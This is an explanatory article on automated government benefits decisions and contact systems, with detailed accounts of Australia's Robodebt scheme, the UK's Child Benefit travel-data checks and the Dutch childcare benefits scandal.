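# Automated benefits and complaints systems and the handling of distressed citizens

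## How states automate benefits decisions and contact with citizens

Governments pay benefits to people who are out of work, ill, disabled, retired, poor or raising children, and for decades they have used computers to work out who gets what. Automated decision-making is the use of software to make a decision about a person, or to do a step that largely settles it, such as calculating a payment or a debt. Contact automation is the use of software to answer, route or close a citizen's call, message or complaint. *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), a consultation paper from the Australian Attorney-General's Department, counts 46 pieces of federal legislation that authorise automated decisions and describes most of the systems in use as relatively simple ones that apply fixed rules.

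Much of the public interest in automated benefits decisions comes from two failures. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts with no legal basis against hundreds of thousands of people, and in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. Benefits systems rely heavily on claimants to notice and challenge mistakes, which many cannot do because they are poor, ill or in crisis.

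### Why agencies automate

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families and may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most other British benefits, has trouble answering its phones. The Independent reported that callers abandoned 5.3 million calls to its in-house lines in 2023-24 and that the average wait was over 15 minutes. A year later the department answered about 43 million calls and missed about one in seven, according to a minister cited in Westminster Brief's *Departmental Response Times*. Each call that a machine can handle properly shortens the wait for other callers.

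Agencies also hope that automation will reduce mistakes. Benefit law is complicated and changes often, and the staff who apply it work under pressure and tend not to stay long. The Attorney-General's Department argues that a well-designed program copes with this better than people do and treats similar cases alike. British ministers had a similar hope for Universal Credit, the monthly payment that replaced six older benefits. *Universal Credit* (Bennett, Currie and Podoletz, 2024) recounts that people on the old tax credits reported their own earnings and sometimes ended the year in arrears because the figures were wrong. Universal Credit takes earnings from employers' payroll returns. DWP also expected the reform to save £8 billion, but the National Audit Office called that figure unproven in 2018.

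Automation can also reduce the work required of citizens. In Catalonia, a 2015 law obliges energy companies to maintain a basic supply to poor households that cannot pay. Proving that a household qualified took five data exchanges, three consents and a manual assessment, and by one estimate more than half of those eligible missed out. A program now gathers the records, applies fixed rules and writes the report for the social worker. The OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security* credits the program with reducing the number who miss out, but gives no figure.

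### Three kinds of automation

Benefits software does three main jobs: it selects people for checks, decides cases and handles contact. They go wrong in different ways.

Selection software may use data matching, which compares two sets of records and lists the people on whom they disagree, or a machine-learning model, which finds patterns in past cases and uses them to score new ones. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that DWP has used an algorithm since 2021 to flag suspect claims for advance payments of Universal Credit. In principle, a flag only sends the claim to an official for review, and an innocent person loses only some time. But if the agency stops the money during the review, the flag has much the same effect on the claimant as a decision against them.

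Decision software determines entitlement to benefits, in whole or in part. Requiring an official's signature may change very little. The Attorney-General's Department lists one arrangement in which a computer recommends a decision and an official signs it without significant analysis, so the program has largely decided the case.

Contact software includes chatbots, phone bots and programs that sort the post. It does not formally affect anyone's entitlement, but a claimant who cannot get past a bot cannot tell staff that their benefit was miscalculated. Agencies may judge the software by its containment rate, the share of contacts that end without reaching a member of staff, whether or not the caller got an answer.

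### One claim, from application to tribunal

Rosa is an invented claimant who works in a shop and has a six-year-old son. Her benefit is much like Universal Credit, with some features from elsewhere.

She applies online on 25 March. Software checks her identity, looks her up in other government databases and tests her answers against the rules. She passes and gets an online account with a journal, which she will use for most of her dealings with the agency.

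Rosa's application date sets her assessment period, which runs from the 25th of each month to the 24th of the next. For each period, a program takes a standard allowance, adds amounts for her son and her rent, and reduces the payment based on the wages in her employer's payroll return. No official needs to check the calculation. The formula is simple but can produce strange results. If Rosa is paid every four weeks, she has thirteen paydays a year but only twelve assessment periods, so one period will include two paydays and her benefit for that month will fall.

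In the autumn, the agency matches its files against travel records. The program finds a booking for Rosa on a flight out of the country but no return flight, and puts her on a list. She never took the flight. The agency decides whether anyone checks this before the next step.

Software can now calculate an overpayment, send a templated letter and start taking repayments out of the claimant's benefit. It can also stop the benefit altogether. *Extreme poverty and human rights* (Alston, 2019), a report to the United Nations, described an Australian system that could suspend jobseekers' payments for a missed requirement with no human involved in the decision.

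When Rosa phones, a voice bot asks her to say briefly why she is calling, then plays a recording, sends her a link or puts her in a queue. According to the OECD, several countries, including Austria and Canada, already use AI to sort documents or direct mail and calls. If Rosa is crying, or her answer fits none of the categories, what happens next depends largely on how the designers programmed the bot to handle callers it cannot classify.

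Rosa can't resolve the problem, so she sends a complaint. A complaint is about how the agency treated her and does not by itself reopen the decision. Software may sort it by topic, draft a reply or close it as a duplicate. Rosa writes that nobody answered the phone and that she does not owe the money. Her message is easy to file as a complaint about the phone line, and then nobody reviews the debt.

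To contest the debt itself, she must first ask the agency to review its own decision (in Britain, a "mandatory reconsideration"). She can go to a tribunal only after this internal review. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, gives this compulsory extra stage as an example of an obstacle that a state may create on purpose. Software may assemble the reviewer's file, and a reviewer who sees only the information that produced the debt will probably reach the same sum.

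The tribunal offers merits review, so it can remake the decision as well as rule on its legality. It uses software for little beyond scheduling and moving documents. Rosa brings payslips and a letter from her son's school and wins, and her debt is cancelled. The matching rule stays the same unless someone asks how many other people it affected.

### What a spreadsheet can do

Neither Rosa's trouble nor the real events behind it required machine learning. In 2025 HMRC matched Child Benefit claimants against Home Office travel data to find people who had moved abroad. A pilot the year before had gone well. Experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that the claimant still had a job in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches, and 54% of all the matches investigated proved ineligible. Those staff were not available when the full rollout began, so HMRC used temporary staff. It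 thought the payroll check was too difficult for them and moved it to the end of the process. The data also covered five years of absences instead of the pilot's one, a change that HMRC had not planned and noticed only afterwards.

By October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries, suspending payment as it opened each one. The National Audit Office estimates that 38% of the cases were ineligible, while 59% were either eligible or dropped out after payroll checks. HMRC attributes the lower yield to letting people confirm eligibility by telephone without documents, so the comparison with the pilot is rough. The data had ordinary flaws. Airline records include people who planned to travel but didn't, and The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family who never left because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. People who flew out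 of Northern Ireland and came home across the land border appeared not to have returned. HMRC still counted £60 million in gross savings.

Idaho used even simpler technology. The state cut the care budgets of people with developmental disabilities, by as much as 40% according to the lawsuit that followed, and refused to disclose the formula because it was a "trade secret". The National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* notes that this secrecy made the cuts almost impossible to appeal. When the courts ordered disclosure, the Associated Press (2014) reported, the formula was found to be a spreadsheet. The case covered about 4,000 people, and an injunction restored about $30 million of assistance a year.

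A machine learning model can pick up the prejudices in its training data, and even its programmers may be unable to explain a particular result. Anyone with a copy of a fixed rule can at least inspect it, but the claimants in Idaho did not have a copy. According to Carney, Robodebt too was little more than an existing data match from which the government had withdrawn the human investigators.

### Why the scale of error changes

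A systemic error is one fault in a rule, dataset or program that produces the same wrong result in many cases. A mistyped figure in a program can make every file it processes wrong, whereas a caseworker who mistypes a figure gets one file wrong.

An average error rate is a poor guide to the danger of automation because it doesn't show how widely the number of errors can vary. If an agency has 100,000 files and its caseworkers, erring independently, get 2% of them wrong, there will be about 2,000 bad files, and the number will rarely be far from that. If the agency instead uses a program that has a 2% chance of containing a fault that ruins every file, and is otherwise perfect, the expected number of bad files is still 2,000, but the actual number will be either zero or 100,000. Real faults usually fall between these extremes, since most affect one class of claimant. An agency can therefore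 lower its average error rate by automating and still risk a failure on a scale that its caseworkers would be very unlikely to produce.

Alston reports that Sweden's employment service had to reverse a digital system in 2018 after problems that had probably made as many as 15% of its decisions incorrect. When a system makes many errors at once, many people try to get them corrected at the same time. HMRC took more than 22,500 calls about the Child Benefit exercise. Software can also correct errors in bulk once someone has found the fault, and HMRC had automatically restored payments to around 40% of the eligible claimants by mid-November.

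### Administrative burden

*Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) gives the standard account of the burdens people face when dealing with the state. Learning costs are the effort of finding out what exists, who qualifies and how to apply. Compliance costs are the forms, documents, travel and time required. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and loss of autonomy. Later writers have added the burden of getting an agency to correct its own errors, which weighed most on Rosa.

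Software can reduce these burdens, as in Catalonia, or move them from the agency to the claimant. Bennett and colleagues interviewed 44 Universal Credit recipients and found that the automated payment system created financial, emotional and time burdens, particularly for people who also had jobs. The sample is too small to show how common these burdens are, but the interviews show that the design of a calculation can itself create them. Earlier research, which focused on politicians and front-line staff, had mostly overlooked this.

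Before its rollout, HMRC expected eligible claimants to face a small administrative burden, but many then received a 14-page letter with over 70 questions. The crisis that makes people need the money also makes it harder to claim. Someone who has just left hospital or a violent partner may have neither the papers nor the concentration to finish such a form, and may have no savings to live on in the meantime. The struggle to claim can then make matters worse. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *How Administrative Burdens Can Harm Health* points to harm from both the lost benefits and the stress of dealing with the bureaucracy.

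### Distress, vulnerability and acute risk

Distress is emotional or practical strain that impairs a person's ability to deal with the agency, and it ranges from confusion or panic to risk of suicide. Vulnerability means circumstances, such as illness or homelessness, that call for different treatment. An agency may record these circumstances on the person's file with a marker called a vulnerability indicator. *Safeguarding vulnerable claimants*, an inquiry by the British Parliament's Work and Pensions Committee, uses "vulnerable" for people who need special care, support or protection to use the service. Officials have not settled on a meaning. Abrahams (2025), who chairs the committee, wrote to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to ask whether it had a "definition" of vulnerability or only a "description", since it had used both words.

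A marker on a claimant's file often does not show whether the claimant is distressed. A man whose file is marked because of a serious long-term illness may have managed his claim calmly for ten years and want only to be left alone. Rosa has no marker on her file and was not distressed until the letter came. Agencies can cause distress themselves, and the National Audit Office's *DWP customer service* (2024) lists it among the effects of poor service. Distress can also come and go in an afternoon, while a marker may stay on a file for years, so a search of the records will miss people like Rosa.

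Acute risk means that a distressed person may soon come to serious harm and needs a human response at once. Most people who are upset about a debt are not at acute risk, but someone who is may have no marker on file and may sound calm on the telephone.

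## Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt was an Australian program for finding people who had earned more than they declared while on benefits. Software compared the income recipients declared with the wages employers had reported to the tax office. Where the two differed, the government often raised a debt that had no basis in law. Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits, lists four official names for the program between 2015 and 2019, but the public called all of them Robodebt.

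The main account is the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by former judge Catherine Holmes that heard 115 witnesses. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its preface and overview, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) sets out the findings chapter by chapter.

### How the proposal reached Cabinet

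The Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy and law, while the Department of Human Services ran the payments service, Centrelink, and dealt with claimants. In 2014, compliance staff at Human Services, under pressure to find savings, proposed using tax records to recover old overpayments in bulk. Lawyers at Social Services warned that the calculation might not be consistent with the legislation. According to the Attorney-General's Department, when Human Services compared debts calculated by averaging income with debts worked out by hand, just over 95% of the averaged debts differed.

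In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, received a briefing that said the plan would need new legislation. He agreed that the departments should work on it. Eleven days later the draft Cabinet submission said that no legislation was required and that the department would assess income the same way as before. It did not mention averaging. Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the measure on 25 March, in a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The Royal Commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed the plan had fundamentally changed in the meantime.

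### Income averaging

Australian law sets a person's benefit by what they earn in each fortnight, so that someone who has no work in a given fortnight gets help in that fortnight. The tax office held only a total for each job, covering whatever period the employer had entered, often the whole financial year. Robodebt's software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period and applied the income test to the result.

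Here is a simplified example. A woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit, earning nothing. She declares all of this correctly. Suppose that she may earn A$150 a fortnight before her benefit falls (the "free area") and then loses 50 cents for each further dollar (the "taper"). The real income tests were more complicated, but the arithmetic works the same way:

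- Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight.
- An income of A$1,000 would reduce her benefit by (A$1,000 − A$150) × 50% = A$425.
- Over 13 fortnights on benefit, the apparent overpayment is A$425 × 13 = A$5,525.

She owes nothing. The scheme also added a penalty of 10%, officially a "recovery fee", which would bring her bill to A$6,077.50.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It can produce too small a debt for someone who earned most of their income while on benefit and hid it. It is most unfair to people who move in and out of work, who are common among benefit claimants. Human Services had seldom used averaging before Robodebt, and then usually where the recipient agreed that the average matched their actual earnings. Robodebt applied it automatically whenever nobody supplied better figures.

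### The reversed burden of proof

Human Services had matched its files with tax data for years. Each year its officers selected the roughly 20,000 files with the biggest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. Before the department could raise a debt, an officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to say what it had paid and when.

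Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services accepted the tax office's figure unless the recipient disproved it. Officers no longer had to investigate, which removed the main limit on how many people the department could pursue. The first plan covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. After the full launch in September 2016, the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files it had once reviewed in a year. The letters asked recipients for an explanation, and some led to no debt.

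Recipients might have to account for wages from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed or would not help, and some recipients did not want a former boss to learn that they had been on benefits. The letters told recipients that they needed to respond but did not invoke any of the legal powers that would have required them to.

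Not responding to the department's letters counted against recipients. About 60% of people in the 2015 pilots did not respond, a far higher share than the department had assumed in its budget. Many of the people it wrote to had left the benefits system years before, and it used whatever address was still on file. Responding could turn out just as badly. The website showed people their employer's name and a total for the period and asked them to confirm it. Many did because the total was correct, but nobody had warned them that the software would then average it. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, according to the department's own count, cited in the Tasmanian Times overview.

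Human Services denied that the letters had an error rate. It said that about 80% of those sent between July and December 2016 had resulted in a debt, and critics replied that the other 20% must be mistakes. Neither figure measures accuracy, because the 80% includes debts calculated by averaging. In 2017 Alan Tudge, the human services minister, had the department add a manual step before any averaging. According to the Attorney-General's Department, averaging was still used in between 52% and 66% of debts over the next three financial years. An official at the manual step who had no payslips on file, and no instruction to get any from the employer, had little information to add to the software's calculation.

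Once a debt existed, the department could deduct repayments from a current benefit, take a tax refund or use private debt collectors. Some people first learned of their debt from the collectors.

### Letters that steered people away from staff

The expected savings depended on recipients using a website instead of dealing with staff. The department had taken advice on "behavioural insights", research on how wording and layout affect what people do, and its officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to go online. The department also told compliance officers to direct recipients to the website. It did not ask welfare organisations how recipients would manage.

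Nobody had tested the screens on recipients before the launch; testing was due in 2017. The system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. When it failed to match an employer's name in the two sets of records, it could count the same wages twice. Uploads failed, the site sometimes went down, and the department's own officers found it hard to use. The debt notices did not explain how the software had calculated the debt. A Senate inquiry heard of letters that never arrived, trouble getting through by phone and a lack of material in other languages, according to a chapter published by the Parliament of Australia.

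The design of the letters therefore affected the debts. If a person could not reach anyone or use the website, the system recorded them as having supplied no information, and the software averaged their income. The people least able to deal with the agency were the most at risk of a false debt. The online system also failed in its aim of reducing the need for staff. So many people needed to speak to someone that the department had to bring in large numbers of short-term and agency workers.

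### Why the vulnerability indicators failed

People with an indicator on their file were supposed to get a different letter and a review with help from staff. In its summary of the report, the Attorney-General's Department described this as a "hopelessly inadequate" way to protect vulnerable people.

Part of the trouble was that officials ruled the indicators for released prisoners and for people with heavy caring responsibilities irrelevant to a compliance review. For at least some of the scheme's life, an indicator also had to be current to count, and the agency's system could remove indicators automatically after a time, without anyone asking the person whether things had improved. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that indicators often "lapsed" in this way, which left very vulnerable people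 in the scheme.

The automatic expiry of indicators was especially harmful because the program looked back over several years. Someone who was seriously ill in 2012 might have had an indicator then, lost it in 2013 and received the standard letter in 2016, asking for payslips from 2012. People who had stopped claiming had less reason to be in touch with the agency, so they were less likely to get a new indicator.

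Other people never had an indicator on their record. In September 2015 Human Services learned that Rhys Cauzzo, a young client, had anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts. The Royal Commission concluded that the department should have put an indicator on his record then. Cauzzo later died by suicide after the department had raised a debt against him. Bill Shorten, a minister in the Labor government that set up the inquiry, told Parliament that the scheme had begun with no extra support for homeless people, people fleeing domestic violence or people with intellectual disabilities, among others. His speech is in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Shorten was attacking political opponents, but the inquiry's findings on the indicators are consistent with his account.

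The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Services Australia stop indicators from expiring automatically and remove one only when the recipient, or evidence about them, confirms that the problem has passed. It wanted the agency to record anything that affects a person's ability to deal with a compliance check, even if their payment does not require them to look for work. It also asked for written rules on who is exempt from a program and, where possible, for those exemptions to appear in the software's technical specification. A program can still send letters to exempt people if the exemption exists only in a policy document. These changes will take staff time, and the inquiry accepted that the agency has to be selective about who gets extra help. The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle, in its *Government response to the Royal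 Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

### What front-line staff warned

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, became concerned in 2015 that the new process did not collect the information an officer needed to investigate a discrepancy or work out a debt. In early 2016 she raised this with her supervisor and an internal help desk, and then with more senior managers. On 25 January 2017 she wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department. The same day, Campbell emailed staff to say that the media had misrepresented the scheme and that the department had not changed how it assessed income. The inquiry found that this statement was false and that Campbell had not engaged with Taylor's concerns.

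Some senior managers, as well as front-line officers, had seen signs of trouble before newspapers took up the issue in December 2016. Karen Harfield, who ran customer compliance, told the inquiry that by about September 2016 she knew averaging was affecting more people than intended, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt inquiry probes department role* (2022).

Some staff also told the inquiry that they felt unprepared for callers who talked of harming themselves. One described being on the phone during several suicide attempts and had since been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. The inquiry cautioned that these witnesses might not be typical of the workforce.

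### Deaths

The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme. It also knew of a third death, which it said appeared to have resulted from a letter sent in 2017. It was "confident" that there had been others, and wrote of people who took their own lives because of the despair the scheme caused.

Nobody knows how many suicides were linked to the scheme. Services Australia could not supply a figure, and the inquiry accepted that such information would be hard to gather reliably. By July 2017 Tudge knew of at least two people who had died by suicide whose families had named the scheme as a factor. He did not order a comprehensive review, and the department's reviews of individual cases did not lead to one.

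### Three more years

According to the overview in the Tasmanian Times, it was apparent by the start of 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, and the government should have dropped it or changed it drastically. Instead, ministers defended it in the media, and Tudge used information about individual recipients to discourage complaints. When tribunal members set aside debts calculated by averaging, the department corrected those cases but continued the scheme. Officials misled the Ombudsman, and ministers then cited the Ombudsman's April 2017 report as proof that the scheme was lawful. In 2018 an outside law firm gave Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible. Social Services paid the bill but never had the advice finalised.

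### How many people, and how much money

Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. The number of debts is usually given as about 794,000, since one person could have several. Other totals count different groups. The government later refunded about 381,000 people. The class action had 648,000 members in 2021, but its settlement paid only some of them.

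The government refunded A$746 million and, according to the Royal Commission, wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. It is unclear whether the larger sum includes the smaller. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion from the scheme but saved only about A$406 million, while running the scheme and winding it up cost about A$971 million. That left a net loss of A$565 million, before the compensation agreed later.

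### Defeat in court and compensation

Legal challenges by two recipients ended averaging. Madeleine Masterton went to the Federal Court in February 2019. Government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish her debt, so the department recalculated it from other evidence, hoping to reduce the debt to zero and end the case without a ruling. Deanna Amato filed her own case in June. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without other evidence that the person's income had been steady. Stuart Robert, the responsible minister, learned of this advice five weeks later.

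The government settled with Amato in November 2019. As part of the settlement, the court declared that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. The government had conceded this point, so no judge decided it after a contested hearing, though news reports often call the declaration a ruling against the scheme. Robert announced on 19 November that the government would stop raising debts based on averaging alone, and the scheme closed in June 2020.

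A class action began on the day of Robert's announcement. The government settled it a year later for A$112 million, including legal costs. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes the money as interest for certain members of the class. Justice Murphy approved the deal in June 2021. He called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" but was not convinced that the government had known from the start that it was unlawful. In remarks quoted in The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021), he said one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

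The Royal Commission then uncovered the early legal warnings and found that Cabinet had been misled, and in September 2024 the claimants' lawyers appealed against the old settlement. The Federal Court approved a new one on 23 June 2026, under which the government pays a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The new settlement is worth up to A$548.5 million including administration and the costs of the appeal, according to SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement*.

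About 125,000 people will share the compensation (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*), an average of A$3,800 each. Members of the class had to register by 6 March 2026 or lose their claim (Federal Court of Australia, *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, 2025). The notices went out by post, email, text message or online inbox, so people who had missed or feared the original letters could miss the compensation in the same way. In August 2026 the company that funded the class action went to the appeals court over its payout (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

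### What ministers and officials said

Morrison told the Royal Commission that officials had presented averaging to him as an established practice, a "foundational way" in which the department worked. The Commission rejected this as untrue. He also relied on the Cabinet paperwork, which said that no legislation was needed. The Commission said that he had signed a briefing that said the opposite and should have asked what had changed.

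Campbell accepted that the Cabinet submission was apt to mislead and called her failure to correct it an "oversight", but the inquiry concluded that she had known it was misleading and stayed silent. Tudge said he was bound by Cabinet's decision. The inquiry accepted that he believed this, though he could still have investigated the problems and raised them with senior colleagues. The inquiry found that Robert had publicly quoted figures for the accuracy of the debts that he knew could not be right. He said Cabinet solidarity required him to defend the government's programs, but the inquiry rejected this defence because nothing compels a minister to make false statements.

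Shorten summarised the former ministers' defence as "no one told us". This was partly true for some of them. Officials had removed references to averaging from the submission, and the inquiry found that Marise Payne, the human services minister in 2015, was entitled to rely on the submission's assurance. The defence is weaker for Morrison, who had received the earlier briefing, and for the ministers who held office after the public criticism of early 2017.

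The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first decided to take no action. An inspector then found that the NACC's head had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a reconsideration led to a full investigation with 35 days of private hearings. The resulting report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services staff while the Cabinet submission was being prepared, and Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

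The anti-corruption commission found no corrupt conduct by Morrison, Campbell or the other two officials, Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino. It examined only particular events and applied a statutory definition of corruption, so its findings do not mean it approved of how the four handled the scheme. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because key admissions from its own investigation are inadmissible in a criminal trial, and it judged the remaining evidence too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

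## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly demanded large repayments of childcare benefit from tens of thousands of parents and treated many of them as fraudsters. The scandal, called the *toeslagenaffaire*, is best known abroad for an algorithm that selected claims for checking. Officials set the debts under a rule that the courts upheld for years, whereas in Robodebt the debts were calculated by averaging.

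Parliament investigated the scandal twice. The first inquiry's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), described in December 2020 what had happened. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), the 2024 report of a second House of Representatives committee, examined how it could have happened.

### Paying first and checking later

Dutch parents buy childcare from a provider, and the state covers a share of the cost that depends on household income. The parent pays the rest, known as the "own contribution". The benefits office, which was a branch of the tax authority at the time of the scandal and is now called Dienst Toeslagen, pays a monthly advance based on the parent's estimate of income and childcare hours. After the year ends, it compares the estimate with the actual figures and pays any shortfall or reclaims any overpayment.

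A parent who got a pay rise or used fewer hours of childcare could owe money without being dishonest. The 2024 committee found that the law made recipients responsible for information that was easy to get wrong and imposed high repayments and fines for mistakes. It concluded that the distinction between fraud and error had disappeared in practice.

### The all-or-nothing rule

The benefit was meant to cover childcare costs that parents had actually paid. The benefits office took this to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid the full cost, including their own contribution, were entitled to nothing for that year. A missing form or an incomplete contract could have the same result. The Council of State, which includes the country's highest general administrative court, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

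Take an invented mother whose childcare costs €12,000 a year and whose income entitles her to 80% of it:

- She receives €9,600 in advances, or €800 a month, and should pay €2,400 herself.
- She can prove that she paid €1,800 of her share, but not the last €600. Her proven costs are €9,600 + €1,800 = €11,400.
- A proportionate rule would give her 80% of €11,400, which is €9,120. She would owe €480.
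- Under the all-or-nothing rule she is entitled to €0 and owes €9,600.

The rule makes her debt twenty times larger. If she made the same mistake three years in a row, she would owe €28,800, even though the money had gone to the childcare provider.

The office had reason to insist on the contribution, since it gives parents a stake in the price and some childminding bureaus had advertised "free" care and charged the state for it. But the office could have addressed this by reclaiming the €480 and fining parents who had deliberately deceived it. The Council of State adopted the proportionate approach in two rulings on 23 October 2019, after many parents had lost their cases.

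### The risk-classification model

From 2013 the benefits office used a machine-learning model to choose claims for manual review. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the office trained the model on past claims that staff had classed as correct or incorrect. The model then scored new claims and changes to existing ones by how likely they were to be incorrect, and an official reviewed those with the highest scores.

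One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Entitlement depended on lawful residence, not citizenship. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The office had dropped the indicator in October 2018. The newspaper Trouw reported in 2021 that a low income also raised the score.

The model predicted "incorrect" claims rather than fraud, and a claim could be incorrect only because of a wrong estimate or a missing document. People on low incomes received larger benefits, so they had more to repay when something was wrong. This made them look like a greater risk to the budget even if they were just as honest as other claimants.

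According to Amnesty, the officials who reviewed the claims received no explanation for the model's high scores. They could not tell whether a score was due to an odd number of hours or a foreign passport, and a person in that position may assume that the computer has found a problem (a tendency called automation bias). The 2024 committee found that the government had passed on "unsubstantiated risk scores", which worsened the effects on people.

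A family selected for review had to send in contracts, invoices and proof of payment, sometimes covering several years. The office could stop the advances during the review. A parent who then could not pay the childcare provider might lose the place and be unable to go to work. If a document was still missing when the review ended, the office applied the all-or-nothing rule to set the debt.

### Harm that did not come from the algorithm

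The model contributed to discrimination in who got checked, but the size of the debts came from the law as officials and judges interpreted it. Under a proportionate rule, a biased model would still have sent too many foreign parents for checks, but the mother in the example would have owed €480. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a parent picked at random, without any model, would still have owed €9,600.

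Many parents came under suspicion without any risk score. In 2013, after news reports about Bulgarian gangs claiming Dutch benefits, the tax authority set up a team to pursue childminding bureaus and other intermediaries suspected of organising fraud. The team treated a bureau's clients as a group. In the best-known case, the tax authority stopped payments to families who used one bureau in Eindhoven, and the National Ombudsman reported in 2017 on the unfair treatment of 232 of them. An advisory committee led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner later called the approach "institutional bias". Here too, officials used nationality when looking for organised fraud.

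The office also refused to let some people repay at a rate they could afford. It could label a parent as responsible for the debt through "intent or gross negligence". The Raad van State's *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie* (2026) explains that this label could block a personal payment plan or an out-of-court debt settlement. Spread over two years, the €9,600 debt comes to €400 a month, a large sum for a household that had qualified for the benefit because of its low income.

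The office also collected debts by withholding other benefits. In a case that the District Court of The Hague decided in November 2026, the office had demanded repayments from a mother for 2007 and for 2011 to 2017, and had taken part of the money from her rent, healthcare and child benefits. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that the court found new demands had piled up on old ones in a "snowball effect" that left the family in serious financial need.

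The recovery operation had recognised 43,753 parents as victims by the end of 2025. That figure includes parents harmed by any of these practices, so it does not measure the harm caused by the model alone.

### What happened to parents who asked for help

Parents in the Eindhoven case sent in evidence, and the office then asked for it again, often without saying what was missing. Objections that the office should have decided within weeks took months or years. When parents took the office to court, their lawyers found that it had left relevant documents out of the file. In 2019, some parents who asked for their own files got pages almost entirely blacked out.

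The all-or-nothing rule made these failures more serious. A parent could avoid the full debt only by supplying the missing item, and so needed to know what it was. Telephone staff often could not see why a decision had been made or change the decision.

In March 2017 one of the office's own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, also warned in a memo that it had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Managers did not follow her advice, and Parliament learned of the memo only in 2020. Palmen is now the state secretary, or junior minister, in charge of the recovery operation.

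Many parents still do not know why the office pursued them. In the preface to the second inquiry's full report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (Tweede Kamer, 2024), the committee recalls victims asking why the government had singled them out. It could explain thirty years of fraud policy but not the decision in each person's case.

### Debts, families and children

Parents whom the office had checked for several years often owed tens of thousands of euros. Presenting the 2024 committee's findings, its chair, Michiel van Nispen, spoke of letters demanding €125,000 within a short time (House of Representatives, *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*). Parents have described losing homes and jobs, and relationships ending under the strain. The recovery law includes a scheme for former partners, but the number of applicants measures how many couples separated,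 whether or not the debts were the cause.

The published counts of children taken into care differ because they cover different periods and because the number of recognised victims kept growing. In October 2021 Statistics Netherlands found that 1,115 children of recognised victims had been taken into care between 2015 and 2020. In 2022 it reported 1,675 for the period from 2015 to the end of 2021.

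Neither figure is a count of children removed because of the scandal. Later in 2022 Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar families and did not find that the scandal had made child protection measures more likely. That result is an average across families, many of whom already had other problems, and it does not rule out that debt was the deciding factor in particular cases. Finding out would require reading the individual files. The government had promised to reassess all the removals, but in September 2026 EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that this would not go ahead for the time being. The programme spoke to a couple whose daughters, aged 12 and 13, had recently come home from foster care.

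In November 2026, the Hague court held the state liable to the children of the mother whose benefits the state had set off. The state argued that it owed its duties under the benefit rules to the parent, and that the children had already received a payment under a separate scheme. The court agreed with the first point but held that the state had breached a wider duty of care, because it could have foreseen what eight years of recoveries would do to the family and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child required it to take the children's interests into account. The court called the case exceptional and said the ruling did not establish liability to every affected child. It has yet to decide how much the children should receive.

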